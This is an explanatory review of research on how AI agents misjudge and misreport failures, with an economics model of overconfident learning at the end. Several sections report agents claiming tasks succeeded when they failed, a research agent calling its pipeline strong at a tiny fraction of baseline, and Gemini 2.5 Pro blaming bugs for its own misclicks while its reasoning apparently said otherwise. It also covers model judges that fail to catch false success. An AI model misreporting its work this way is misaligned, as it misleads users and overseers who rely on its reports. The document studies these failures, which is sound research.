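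The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% to 89% across models, but this range combines two benchmarks that tested different models. On tau2-bench, GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate at 13% and Qwen3-Max-Thinking the highest at 79%. On AppWorld, the rates ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder, both much older models. These rates count only failed runs, so a model with a high rate may mislead few users if it seldom fails. Among all tau2-bench runs, about 6% were false successes.

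Sinha and colleagues found that thinking stopped Qwen3 models from being misled by their own earlier errors, but those models could recompute the answer from their context. An agent has to check something outside its context, such as whether a refund reached a database. This difference may explain why the result for Qwen3-Max-Thinking seems to conflict with their finding. In the cases of false success that Advani inspected, the model's reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked but no check that it had.

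#### Why easier tasks had more false success

On AppWorld, agents falsely claimed success less often as tasks got harder, in 88% of failures at the easiest level, 76% at the next and 70% at the hardest. Advani's explanation is that agents stop too early on easy tasks. At the easiest level, failed runs that ended in a false claim averaged 23 calls, while failed runs without one averaged 37. At the hardest level, the runs with false claims were longer, averaging 51 calls against 34, so stopping early can't explain the false claims there.

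Easy tasks may also produce fewer visible obstacles. An agent that adds the wrong song to a playlist gets no error, while one that tries to pay with an expired card probably does. The differences between apps fit this explanation. The rate was 94.5% for Spotify tasks, which mostly involve reading data, and 65.2% for Amazon tasks, where agents have to place orders and make payments. Repeated attempts to place an order were also among the best predictors of an honest report, perhaps because a failed order gives the agent a visible problem to report.

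A higher rate of false claims among failures doesn't mean that easy tasks produce more false claims in total, because agents presumably fail fewer easy tasks.

The telecom tasks in tau2-bench had the lowest rate of false successes, at only 3% of failures, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the environment and check whether a repair worked, which may make it hard for a false claim to last until the end of the conversation. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom is only one domain, with 15 false successes, and it also differs from the others in other ways.

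### Why model judges miss false success

Developers often ask a second language model to read the record of a run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on 295 tau2-bench runs, using several prompts, and measured their performance by AUROC. Here, AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

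Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64. Several judges did no better than guessing. Giving the judges the official task specification, including the expected actions, did not help, so a lack of information about the task is a poor explanation for their low scores.

Advani concludes that the judges rely on confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success. A false success ends with the same kind of message as a real one, so the judge makes a similar mistake to the agent's when it treats a statement that the action worked as evidence that it did.

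The closing message can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed it, Sonnet's score rose from 0.58 to 0.64, but Llama 3.3's hardly changed and DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. Confident language earlier in the run may have a similar effect. The judges may also be bad at using a long series of tool calls to work out what state the database should be in.

The AppWorld results are weaker evidence against judges than they seem. The best judge scored 0.54 there, and Advani says that judges mistook long sequences of calls for completed work. But this test compared false successes with honest failures. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was always no. A perfect judge that was equally sure each time would score 0.5, so a result near 0.5 doesn't show that the judges failed.

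A much simpler classifier did better on tau2-bench. Advani trained it on the frequency of words and word pairs in the runs, and it scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. The 10% of runs it ranks as most suspicious include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. About half of its warnings are false alarms. Its score also fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse. It evidently learned what false claims look like in one line of business, and it doesn't check whether a refund exists.

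### Contradicting evidence in failed runs

An agent that makes a false claim at the end of a run may or may not have had evidence against it. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs. Nearly all the runs came from two systems in which several agents work together on research questions. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of agents with expert roles.

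Claude, a language model, annotated each record after reading it in full. It identified the earliest error that contributed to the failure and the later step where the failure became visible, for example in a wrong final answer. It then looked for anything before that later step that contradicted the error.

It found contradicting evidence in 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%). In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in 7 runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, about twice as many as the 19 in which an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. The paper doesn't classify the remaining run. The annotator found no contradicting evidence in the other 27 failed runs.

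These numbers don't tell us how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the researchers studied only failed runs. An agent that notices a contradiction and corrects its mistake will often succeed, and its run then never enters the sample. Suppose that agents meet contradicting evidence in 1,000 runs, and that they always fail if they ignore it. Consider two possibilities:

- The agents act on the evidence in 900 runs and recover in 890 of them. That leaves 110 failed runs, and the agents acted on the evidence in 10 of those, or 9%.
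- The agents act on the evidence in only 100 runs and never recover. All 1,000 runs fail, and the agents acted on the evidence in 10% of them.

The observed share, 7 out of 68 (about 10%), is about equally consistent with agents that nearly always respond to evidence and agents that nearly always ignore it. Only data that include successful runs can distinguish between the two.

The sample also isn't random, because the researchers started with 20 runs of varied length and then annotated batches until their budget ran out. They excluded seven very long records. They report no systematic human check of the annotator's labels. Among runs that already had a human label for the original error, the annotator's choice was within one step of that label in 59%. The researchers checked by hand the 11 runs in which the annotator chose a later step than the human label. The annotator also knew that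 each run had failed, and a line that looks decisive in hindsight may have been one detail on a long web page when the agent saw it.

Some agents may have had no chance to use the evidence. In 55% of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator, which ended the run, and the surrounding software, rather than an agent, then printed the final answer. Some of those agents might have corrected the error if they had been able to continue.

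### New plans that keep the old belief

An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and an agent only expressed uncertainty in another 14. A response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the false belief or faulty plan that the error had introduced, though four removed part of it.

The zero is less striking than it seems, because the annotator recorded an error only if its consequences reached the final failure. An error that an agent had completely removed would normally not have counted. How the responses failed is more useful to know.

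Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a record of progress and makes a new plan when it detects that its agents are repeating themselves. According to Wang and colleagues, the new plan typically changes the next action but is still based on the belief that caused the loop, and the loop returns in a different form.

The agent that waited for Alex Turner never made a new plan, but its situation shows how a new plan can fail for the same reason as the old one. Suppose a monitor had warned it after 20 turns that it was making no progress. The agent believed that Alex had received its question, so it might sensibly have sent a reminder in the same conversation or waited longer between checks. Both would have failed because the question never reached Alex. The warning would have ruled out one action, but the agent would still have ranked the others as if Alex had the question. Checking the recipient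 would have become an obvious step only if the agent had treated delivery as uncertain.

The context makes this harder because a new plan usually goes below the old record, which still contains the false statement, and the model reads both. In Serval's experiment, one altered number in a model's history kept its count wrong until an outside message supplied the correct count.

Returning to an earlier point in the run often would not help either. The annotator judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the agent would have followed it again. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgments.

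### Ignored results in scientific work

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how agents handle evidence, without selecting runs because they had failed. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight scientific domains. Some tasks have a known procedure, such as simulating a material. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify an unknown compound. The project included more than 25,000 runs, but the analysis of reasoning used only 626 records.

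Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated that sample by marking each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and judgment, then linking them where the text showed a connection, such as a result that informed a later conclusion. Evidence counted as ignored if it was not linked to any of the agent's conclusions. Three experts reviewed 25 of the records and agreed with 95.7% of the annotations.

In 68% of the records, the agent ignored at least some evidence. It never revised a hypothesis in 71%, and contradicting evidence led it to a new hypothesis in only 26%. In one record, Claude asked for compounds with a particular formula and got a list of 20 that included the correct answer. It then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list.

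It is hard to tell from these rates how often agents made mistakes. An agent has no reason to revise a correct hypothesis, and an unused result may have been unimportant. The rate of ignored evidence was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a known procedure, where agents performed best, and was 60% in tasks that depend on testing hypotheses. Claude ignored evidence in 81% of its records and GPT-OSS in 35%, but Claude called more tools and so had more results to leave unused. Claude was also the most likely to revise a belief after a contradiction, at 41% compared with 13% for GPT-OSS.

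The annotation can also miss a correction that the agent makes without comment. In one record, GPT-4o was setting up a simulation and mistook a folder named "SW" for a data file, and several attempts failed. Ríos-García and colleagues present this as a belief the agent never revised, because it never wrote that the assumption was wrong. But a later version of its script names a file inside that folder, so the agent seems to have fixed the path.

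In another, less ambiguous record, Claude was trying to identify a compound from its proton NMR spectrum. In such a spectrum, groups of hydrogen atoms produce separate signals, and the size of each signal shows how many hydrogens are in the group. Claude hypothesized that the compound was an isopropyl ester, which has two identical methyl groups with six hydrogens in total.

The agent tested this properly by simulating the spectrum of its candidate. The simulation had a signal for six hydrogens at position 1.46, while the measured spectrum had one for three hydrogens at 1.43. The agent noted the difference and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer. It explained that simulations are approximate and listed four features of the measured spectrum as its key evidence.

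The explanation doesn't work. An approximate simulation can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogens follows from the structure. One of the four features the agent cited, a signal at 5.05 split into four peaks, even counts against its answer. Four peaks normally mean three neighbouring hydrogens, but the corresponding hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six neighbours and should produce seven peaks.

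The agent had run a suitable test, read the result correctly and drawn the right conclusion, so the error was not due to missing or unread evidence. The agent may have had nothing better to submit, since the annotated record contains no new hypothesis between the rejection and the final answer.

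## What do agents blame when they do see a failure?

When Claude submitted the compound it had just ruled out, it blamed the mismatch on the simulation, which it called approximate. That explanation let Claude keep its hypothesis instead of looking for a new one.

### One error message, four causes

Suppose an agent asks a server for ten years of sales records and gets the message "request timed out". At least four explanations fit:

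- The agent made a slip, such as mistyping the server's address. It should correct the address and try again.
- The method is bad, because the server can never collect ten years of records within its time limit. The agent should ask for one year at a time.
- The environment is broken, because the server is down. The agent should wait or ask someone for help.
- The agent had bad luck, because the server randomly drops one request in fifty. It should send the same request again and keep its method.

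The agent can't tell from the message alone which explanation is right, and repeating the request helps only a little. Suppose the agent gives each of the four causes a probability of 25% and sends the identical request again. The second request has a 2% chance of failing if the first failure was bad luck, and is certain to fail under the other three causes. After a second failure, the probability of bad luck falls to 0.02 / 3.02, or about 0.7%, but the other three causes are still equally likely. To distinguish between them, the agent has to do something different, such as rereading the address or asking for a single day's records.

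Agents sometimes identify the cause of a failure correctly. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a web agent that typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field of an airline's site. It recognised the mistake at the next step and later reopened the site to continue. But in *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark with many interdependent tools, models often treated a temporary glitch as a permanent obstacle and abandoned the task.

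### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its bug reports

AI Village, a public experiment that began in April 2025, has produced an unusually long record of how one agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, has explained its failures. In the experiment, language models from several companies each get a computer with internet access, share a group chat, and work on shared goals for weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro joined in the first month.

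In one early competition, each agent had to open an online shop and make as much profit as possible. Gemini reported that the "Publish" button on a printing site did not respond, that a drawing program called XPaint opened whenever it tried to proceed, and that it could not reach its files. It then published a plea for help from "a Trapped AI". AI Village later published Gemini's account of the competition with corrections from human editors, who said that most of the bugs were Gemini's mistakes. They said it had clicked in the wrong places, filled in fields incorrectly and blamed the system. A staff member who investigated found that Gemini was misusing a tool for locating where to click on the screen.

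The XPaint report should have made Gemini suspicious. A web page can't normally start a drawing program on the user's computer, but a click on the program's icon can.

An agent that doesn't know how often it misclicks could reach Gemini's conclusion by sound reasoning. Suppose that a button is broken 1% of the time, that 20% of the agent's clicks miss, and that nothing happens in either case. When nothing happens, the probability that the button is broken is

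0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 5%.

If the agent believes that only one click in a thousand misses, the same calculation gives about 91%. (Economists have a theory in which overconfidence pushes blame outward in a similar way.)

Gemini was also partly right. The editors acknowledge that its terminal scaffolding, the software that connects the model to the command line, did have a fault at one point. Real faults make this kind of error harder to correct, because the agent can point to times when the system was broken.

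After the staff member's diagnosis, Gemini called the experience humbling. In the same account, it mentioned more bugs on other platforms and considered donating its $22 profit to a browser stability project.

#### Correction and relapse

*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, an essay by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes how Gemini later led the other agents in a week of debugging that documented 26 supposed bugs. The two are outside observers who have watched the project for many hours, and they say their essay is far from rigorous. When the project's director told the agents that their problems were mainly user error, Gemini accepted this completely. It wrote in its memory that the named faults were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". But during a later chess tournament, it asked the help desk to deal with "game-breaking bugs". The staff suggested workarounds because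 it was the last day, and Gemini quit the tournament.

In 2026, Gemini wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", which claimed to prove that an intelligent adversary was acting through the system. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, the staff asked the other agents to help. Some suggested that Gemini might be wrong, and others urged it not to dismantle its firewall. Gemini dropped its plan, tried working normally and concluded that everything worked. This took nine minutes, and the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later.

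Gemini went back to working on its goals, but no more successfully than before. The intervention had stopped it from blaming an adversary for its failures, but it now blamed bugs and was no more likely to suspect its own clicks.

The recovery may also have been less durable than that account suggests, since AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile that runs to late November 2026, reports that Gemini's retraction did not last long. According to the profile's summary, which a language model wrote and which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, Gemini blames its tools before checking and takes the accusation back when someone shows it the logs. Twice, for example, it thought that all its code repositories had vanished, when it had misread the output of a command that lists them. Specific evidence evidently corrected one claim at a time, but Gemini still blamed its tools first when something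 else failed.

Gemini may not always have believed its bug reports. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that its displayed reasoning had begun treating many problems as misclicks, while its messages and memory continued to report bugs. If the displayed reasoning is accurate, some of the reports may have been misleading rather than mistaken. But they suspect that a separate model rewrites the reasoning before anyone sees it. Models' accounts of what influenced them are also unreliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that, for several kinds of outside information, Qwen3-8B reported being influenced by the information in about half of the cases where it had made no difference to the answer.

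This evidence comes from one model in one setting. Two Claude agents had their shops open while Gemini was still trying to log in, which makes a general fault in the platform less likely. It also means other models may not share Gemini's habits.

### Blaming the settings and keeping the plan

Agents that do research tend to blame something in their own work. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents the data, code and existing methods behind five recent machine learning papers, but withheld the new method each paper introduced. The agent had to devise a method that beat the existing ones, called baselines. An agent built on GPT-5 did so in 1 of 15 runs.

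After reading the records of more than 35 runs, the researchers concluded that agents commit to an approach early. When results are poor, they blame the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) or say training needs more time, and they seldom question the approach itself. The researchers give examples of this but don't count how often it happened.

The main example is a task about replay buffers, where a learning program stores past experience so that it can train on it again. The withheld method adds artificial experience made by a generative model, and in this run the researchers had told the agent its core idea. When returns (the program's total rewards) were near zero, the agent wrote that they "should improve substantially". Later it wrote that results would improve as long-running jobs continued. It then wrote that its pipeline was in a "strong state", when the average return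 was about 17, against a baseline of 3,395. The final average was 71.

The logs contained a better explanation. The buffer for artificial experience was empty at every checkpoint because the generator had never produced anything, and more training time could not have fixed that.

Abandoning the approach would have been a mistake too, since the published method built on the same idea reached 4,101. The fault was in the agent's implementation, and inspecting the buffer would have revealed it. An agent that gets a terrible result therefore needs to check whether its method actually ran before it questions the approach.

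Agents in ResearchGym also explained similar evidence in opposite ways. In one run, Claude Code was training a model when the log file stopped growing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13, the agent checked the file at least six times and noted that the timestamp was stuck. It decided the output might be buffered, meaning the program was holding back text to write later, and kept waiting, but the training had crashed. In another run, the GPT-5 agent started three jobs in parallel, saw empty logs, concluded the jobs had failed, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes.

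Buffering and failure are both reasonable first guesses when a log shows no new output. Neither agent ran a test that could distinguish between the two, such as checking whether the program had saved any new results.

Blaming the settings lets an agent keep its plan, because it can easily change a setting and leave everything else as it was. This isn't self-serving in the usual sense, since the agent chose the settings itself. Garikaparthi and colleagues add that agents often changed several things at once, so even if the results had improved, they could not have known which change was responsible.

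### The same failure in a different role

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests directly for self-serving blame by holding the failure constant and changing only whose failure it is. The test draws on actor-observer asymmetry, a term from social psychology for the tendency to explain one's own failures by circumstances and other people's by their character or ability. For example, a driver who arrives late blames the traffic, while the people waiting blame the driver.

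The researchers had GPT-5.1 write 200 short records of failures with debatable causes. In one, an agent asked to "clean up" some code removes unused parts, although the request may have meant something else. Half of the records involve a human user and an agent, and half involve two agents. Each model under test read every record twice, once after being told that it was the agent that had acted and once after being told that it was reviewing another agent's work. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause (the agent's own fault) and an external one.

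The table gives the percentage of records in which each model blamed the agent, worked out from Li and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Human and agent: as actor | Human and agent: as reviewer | Two agents: as actor | Two agents: as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95 | 99 | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 94 | 43 | 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 96 | 37 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 96 | 39 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55 | 80 | 35 | 61 |
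| QwQ-32B | 77 | 92 | 32 | 53 |

Every model blamed the agent less when the model was supposed to be that agent. The difference was 4 to 25 percentage points in the records with a human and 13 to 26 points in those with two agents. These differences, shown in the table, subtract the cases where the judgment moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues don't subtract those cases when they report that the asymmetry appeared in over 20% of cases for most models. GPT-5.1's result with human users could easily be chance, since five of its judgments moved in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

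The models had no general tendency to excuse themselves. When the other party was a human user, all of them accepted the blame in most cases even when they were the actors, and GPT-5.1 did so 95% of the time. Deference to users may explain this, but so may the scenarios. The instructions for writing the human records specified an agent that follows a request literally and misses something obvious to a person, which makes the agent easy to blame.

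Another weakness of the design is that the second prompt changed the model's job as well as its identity, since a reviewer's job is to find faults. Testing a model that reviewed its own work, or one that only watched another agent, would show how much of the difference comes from ownership. The models also hadn't actually performed any of the actions.

#### Training a model to check its first reaction

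Li and colleagues also propose a correction called ReTAS. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write its diagnosis in three parts: the explanation its role suggests, a check of that explanation against the evidence, and a final attribution with a next action. Training began with worked examples from GPT-5.1 and continued with GRPO, which rewarded the model for following the format, naming the right cause and giving the right answer.

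The researchers needed failures with a known cause, so they used questions that a model answers from retrieved documents or database descriptions. The cause was external if the necessary evidence was missing, and internal if the evidence was there but the model still answered wrong.

On financial questions, the untrained model named the right category 50% of the time when it had to consider both roles. Instructions to use the three parts raised this to 58%, and full training raised it to 71%. The share of cases in which the model blamed circumstances when it was the actor but blamed the agent when it was the reviewer fell from 22.7% to 5.4%.

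The results on database questions are less convincing. Accuracy rose from 35% to 61%, but 672 of the 1,034 test cases contained a correct answer and no failure. If the score covers every case, a model that always said "correct" would get 65%. The reward-based stage also made almost no difference, since the worked examples alone had brought accuracy to 61.2%.

ReTAS depends on the decisive evidence being in the context. It might have helped Claude with the isopropyl ester. It would help an agent less if its click had missed a button, unless the agent could see where the click had landed.

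### Two results that point the other way

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, found that agents were much less likely to identify the origin of a defect correctly when it lay with their own company, but showed that this was not because they were excusing their own side. Six agents handled successive steps of a simulated supply chain, from raw materials to the shop. Arslan planted a defect at one step, and any agent that noticed a problem could report where it thought the problem had started. When each step belonged to a different company, GPT-4.1 Mini identified the origin correctly in 37% of cases if the fault lay with another company and 6% if it lay with its own. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 64% and 19%.

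The comparison didn't separate the effect of ownership from that of position. An agent at the step where the defect enters finds it in its incoming material, so it looks further up the chain. Arslan therefore examined a version in which one company owned all six steps and no agent had a rival company to blame. For agents one step after the defect, accuracy still ranged from 5% to 98%, depending on where in the chain the defect was. At matching positions, results were nearly the same with one company as with three, which rules out company loyalty as the main cause. The test can't fully rule out a tendency to excuse one's own step, because changing who owns the chain doesn't change which agent is at the faulty step.

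The same experiment shows how an attribution spreads once an agent writes it down. A separate auditor model read the agents' reports and named the origin of the fault. When none of GPT-4.1 Mini's reports named the true origin, the auditor found it in 4% of cases. Deleting only the clause with each agent's suspected origin raised this to 45%. When the reports included the true origin, the same deletion lowered the auditor's accuracy from 71% to 56%. The auditor adopted the agents' mistakes even though it had no reason to protect anybody. Something similar may have happened in AI Village, where Kozobarich and Horwitz saw Claude agents give up on tasks after reading Gemini's bug reports.

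*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg et al., 2026) compared agents with people in a two-player foraging game. Each player chose one of nine places, and those further out offered larger rewards but had a higher risk of a predator attack. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result, then each player divided the credit or blame on a scale from 0 to 1. Egocentric bias was the share of credit a player claimed after successes minus the share of blame it accepted after attacks. It averaged 0.081 for people and 0.031 for agents.

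The agents were all copies of Llama-3.3-70B with different attitudes to risk, and they chose the exact midpoint of the scale 74% of the time. An agent that always splits responsibility evenly has a bias of zero, so a habit of giving the middle answer could account for much of the difference. The difference also reversed when agents had made the riskier choice, and so had done more to cause the attack. They were then more self-serving than people, claiming 0.66 of the credit on average but accepting only 0.57 of the blame. People in that position claimed the same share of the credit and accepted 0.62 of the blame.

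### How self-serving are language models?

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes self-serving bias in people as crediting success to one's own ability and blaming failure on circumstances. In controlled tests, language models show a modest version of this bias, becoming somewhat more likely to blame something else when told that a failure was their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a related effect in ten models, which often rated an action more favourably when it appeared to be their own. The tendency to shift blame varies widely with the model, the other party and the wording, and when the other party is a human user, models mostly blame themselves.

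There is much weaker evidence that this bias causes agents to misattribute failures while working on tasks. The ResearchGym agents blamed settings they had chosen themselves. Gemini did blame its tools, but an agent that can't tell where its clicks land would do that even without a bias in its own favour. Attribution is also hard for models with nothing to defend. Arslan cites an earlier benchmark in which the best automatic method found the decisive wrong step in only 14.2% of failed runs.

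An experiment on Gemini's misclicks could help distinguish these explanations. Some runs would mark where the last click landed on each screenshot. Others would attribute the same clicks to another agent. If the marker eliminated most of the bug reports, missing information would be the better explanation. If Gemini still blamed the button for its own misses but not for the other agent's, that would be strong evidence of bias.

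## How does a wrong estimate of one's own ability distort learning?

An agent that overrates its own accuracy, as Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done with its clicks, also acts on its conclusions. If it wrongly thinks a website is broken, it will use the site differently, perhaps with worse results, which it will then have to explain too.

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) analyses this loop mathematically. It shows that an agent that overrates its own ability can start with a correct view of the world, update it by Bayes' rule, and still move further from the truth as it gains experience.

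### How overconfidence misleads a careful learner

In one example, a team member overestimates his own ability. The team's results disappoint him, and he concludes that his teammates are less able than he had thought. He then does more of the work himself, which makes the results worse and lowers his opinion of his teammates further.

In a simple version of the model, the agent's output in each period is

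output = a + φ − L(e − φ) + noise.

Here *a* is the agent's ability, φ (phi) is an outside condition, and *e* is the agent's action. For example, φ could be a teammate's skill and *e* the amount of work the agent hands over, which should match that skill. L is the loss from a poor match, which is zero when *e* equals φ and grows as they move apart. The noise averages zero.

The agent knows this formula but sees only its total output, not the loss separately. It learns about φ by Bayes' rule and follows a greedy policy, always taking the action that currently looks best. Here, that action is to set *e* to its estimate of φ.

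The agent's only flaw is that it is certain of a wrong value for its own ability, *a*. It gives the true value a probability of zero, so no amount of data can correct the error. Economists call a model misspecified when its set of hypotheses leaves out the truth.

Suppose the loss is 0.8 per unit of mismatch, so L(x) = 0.8|x|. The agent's true ability is 5, but the agent believes it is 6. The true φ is 10, and the agent's initial estimate of it is correct.

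If the agent's action stays fixed at 10, the agent at first expects an output of 6 + 10 = 16 but gets 15 on average. It can't doubt its ability, so it concludes that φ is below 10. Its estimate settles at about 9.44, which fits the average output because 6 + 9.44 − 0.8 × 0.56 ≈ 15. The estimate is slightly wrong but harmless, since the action is still right and the agent now predicts its output correctly.

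An agent that can change its action will lower it to 9.44. This creates a real mismatch, and average output falls to 14.56. The agent expected 15.44 because it believes that its action matches φ perfectly, so it lowers its estimate of φ again. The table shows the first steps, assuming that the agent keeps each action until its average output is clear and then relies on that latest average.

| Round | Action | Output the agent expects | Average output it gets | New estimate of φ |
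|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 16.00 | 15.00 | 9.44 |
| 2 | 9.44 | 15.44 | 14.56 | 8.95 |
| 3 | 8.95 | 14.95 | 14.16 | 8.51 |
| 4 | 8.51 | 14.51 | 13.81 | 8.12 |
| Limit | 5.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 | 5.00 |

Each round covers a ninth of the remaining distance to 5, so the estimate is still about 5.47 after 20 rounds.

The estimate falls this far because the agent's reactions preserve most of the gap between expected and real output. When the estimate drops by 1, expected output drops by 1, but real output also drops by 0.8 because the action now fits worse. The gap therefore shrinks by only 0.2. It starts at 1, so the estimate has to fall by 5 to close it. This agent loses 4 units of output by overrating its ability by 1, entirely because of its own adjustments.

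More generally, if the loss is k|x| and the agent overrates its ability by Δ, its estimate of φ ends up Δ/(1 − k) too low, and it loses kΔ/(1 − k) of output. With Δ = 1 and k = 0.5, the estimate is off by 2 and the loss is 1. With k = 0.9, the estimate is off by 10 and the loss is 9. The agent ends up further from the right action when a poor action reduces output more, even though larger losses might be expected to help it learn. Heidhues and colleagues prove this result for a broader class of output functions.

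They also prove that an agent that updates in every period will reach the same final belief with probability one. The theorem requires a smooth loss function. The function 0.8|x| has a corner at zero, but rounding it off slightly would satisfy this requirement.

#### Quitting a good task

The spiral can also make an overconfident agent give up too soon. Suppose the agent in the example can switch at any time to another task that pays 13. At first it expects 16 from its current task, so it stays. Once its estimate of φ falls below 7, which happens after eight rounds in the table, it expects less than 13 and leaves. The task it abandons would have paid 15 with the right action, so an agent with an accurate view of its ability would have stayed.

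Heidhues and colleagues' model predicts that overconfident agents will move too often from one task to the next, blaming a new outside condition each time. They had no direct evidence for this prediction. Gemini's departure from the chess tournament over "game-breaking bugs" looks similar, although the record doesn't show what Gemini expected from staying. Heidhues and colleagues agree that overconfidence can also make agents persist too long, as people usually expect, for instance when a task was never worth starting.

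### Why underconfidence is less harmful

Now suppose the agent believes its ability is 4. It takes action 10, expects 14 and gets 15. Since it can't attribute the extra 1 to its own ability, it concludes that φ is higher than it thought. If it again waits for a clear average, its estimate rises to 15, because 4 + 15 − 0.8 × 5 = 15.

It then raises its action to 15, expects an output of 19 and gets 11. This large shortfall pushes its estimate back down to about 10.56. At that estimate, its output matches the 14.56 it expects, so it stops adjusting. In the long run it loses only about 0.44 from underrating its ability by 1, compared with 4 for the overconfident agent.

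The difference comes from how the agent's mistakes affect the gap between expected and actual output. When an underconfident agent raises its estimate too far, it expects more output but produces less because of the poor match. The gap therefore closes by 1.8 for each unit of error in the estimate, instead of 0.2. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, with this kind of output function, an underconfident agent's long-run loss is always smaller than the amount by which it underrates itself. An overconfident agent's loss can be many times its error.

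### Why the agent never sees a contradiction

When the overconfident agent's estimate reaches 5, it expects an output of 11 and gets 11 on average, so its results no longer give it a reason to change its mind. Economists call this state a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The random variation doesn't reveal the mistake either. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the differences between the agent's actual and expected output in each period would have the same distribution as the noise.

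The agent's remaining error concerns actions it no longer takes. It believes that returning to action 10 would produce 6 + 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 7, when the true figure is 15. Since 7 is worse than the 11 it already gets, it never goes back to action 10, which is a case of lock-in.

If the agent had to keep taking both actions, its average output of 11 at action 5 would imply that φ is 5, and its average of 15 at action 10 would imply that φ is 9.44. No single value of φ fits both results if its ability is 6, so the agent would have reason to doubt its estimate of its ability.

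An agent could also collect this evidence by exploring, which means choosing an action for the information it may provide. Heidhues and colleagues analysed an agent that plans ahead and will give up some output now for useful information later. They proved that this agent still reaches the same wrong belief as a greedy one, because it becomes sure of φ as its data accumulate and stops seeing any value in further experiments. Their proof covers only output functions that are linear in φ, which excludes the example above.

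#### Switching to another model of oneself

The overconfident agent took action 10 at the beginning, and those early results fit badly with its final belief. But the agent is certain of its estimate of its own ability, so it never treats those results as evidence against that estimate, and later results soon outnumber them.

An agent that kept a second hypothesis in reserve might do better. Suppose the second hypothesis is that its ability is 5. Combined with φ = 10, this explains both the average of 15 at action 10 and the average of 11 at action 5. If the agent kept its early results and compared how well the two hypotheses fit all its data, it would have good reason to switch to the second.

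In a 2021 paper, the economist Cuimin Ba studied agents that change models when a competing one fits the data better by a large enough margin. Some wrong models persist even then. Being able to change models helps only if the agent's data can distinguish the models. In the example, suppose an agent takes over from a predecessor and starts with the estimate φ = 5. It takes action 5 from the beginning and has no results from action 10. Both hypotheses then predict an average output of 11, so its data give it no reason to switch.

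#### Where the certainty could come from

Complete certainty about one's ability is an extreme assumption. Heidhues and colleagues use it to represent whatever keeps people from revising flattering views of themselves. They also show that biased learning can produce the same result without this assumption.

In this variant, the agent starts out unsure of its ability. Besides its output, it observes a measure of how much it contributed relative to the outside condition, but it reads this measure as 2 units more favourable to itself than it is. In the example, the agent would come to believe its ability is 6 instead of 5, and its estimate of φ would again end at 5. A persistent habit of taking slightly too much credit is therefore enough to produce the same wrong estimate of φ.

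Claude v1.3's tendency to favour evidence that its own choices were right is loosely similar, though Schubert and colleagues didn't measure what the model believed about its ability.

### When the spiral disappears

Overconfidence does no lasting harm if ability and the outside condition affect output only through a combined total. Suppose that the agent chooses how much effort to make, and that the right effort equals the team's total ability:

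output = (a + φ) − 0.8|e − (a + φ)|.

With the same numbers as before, the true total is 15. The agent believes it is 16, makes an effort of 16 and gets 14.2. The total that explains this result is 15, so the agent lowers its estimate of φ from 10 to 9. It now underrates its teammate by as much as it overrates itself, so it chooses the correct effort of 15 and gets the best possible output.

Being unable to separate the two causes protects the agent here, though it normally makes learning harder. The agent needs to know only the total, and its two errors cancel out. In the original example the errors don't cancel, because the right action depends on φ alone.

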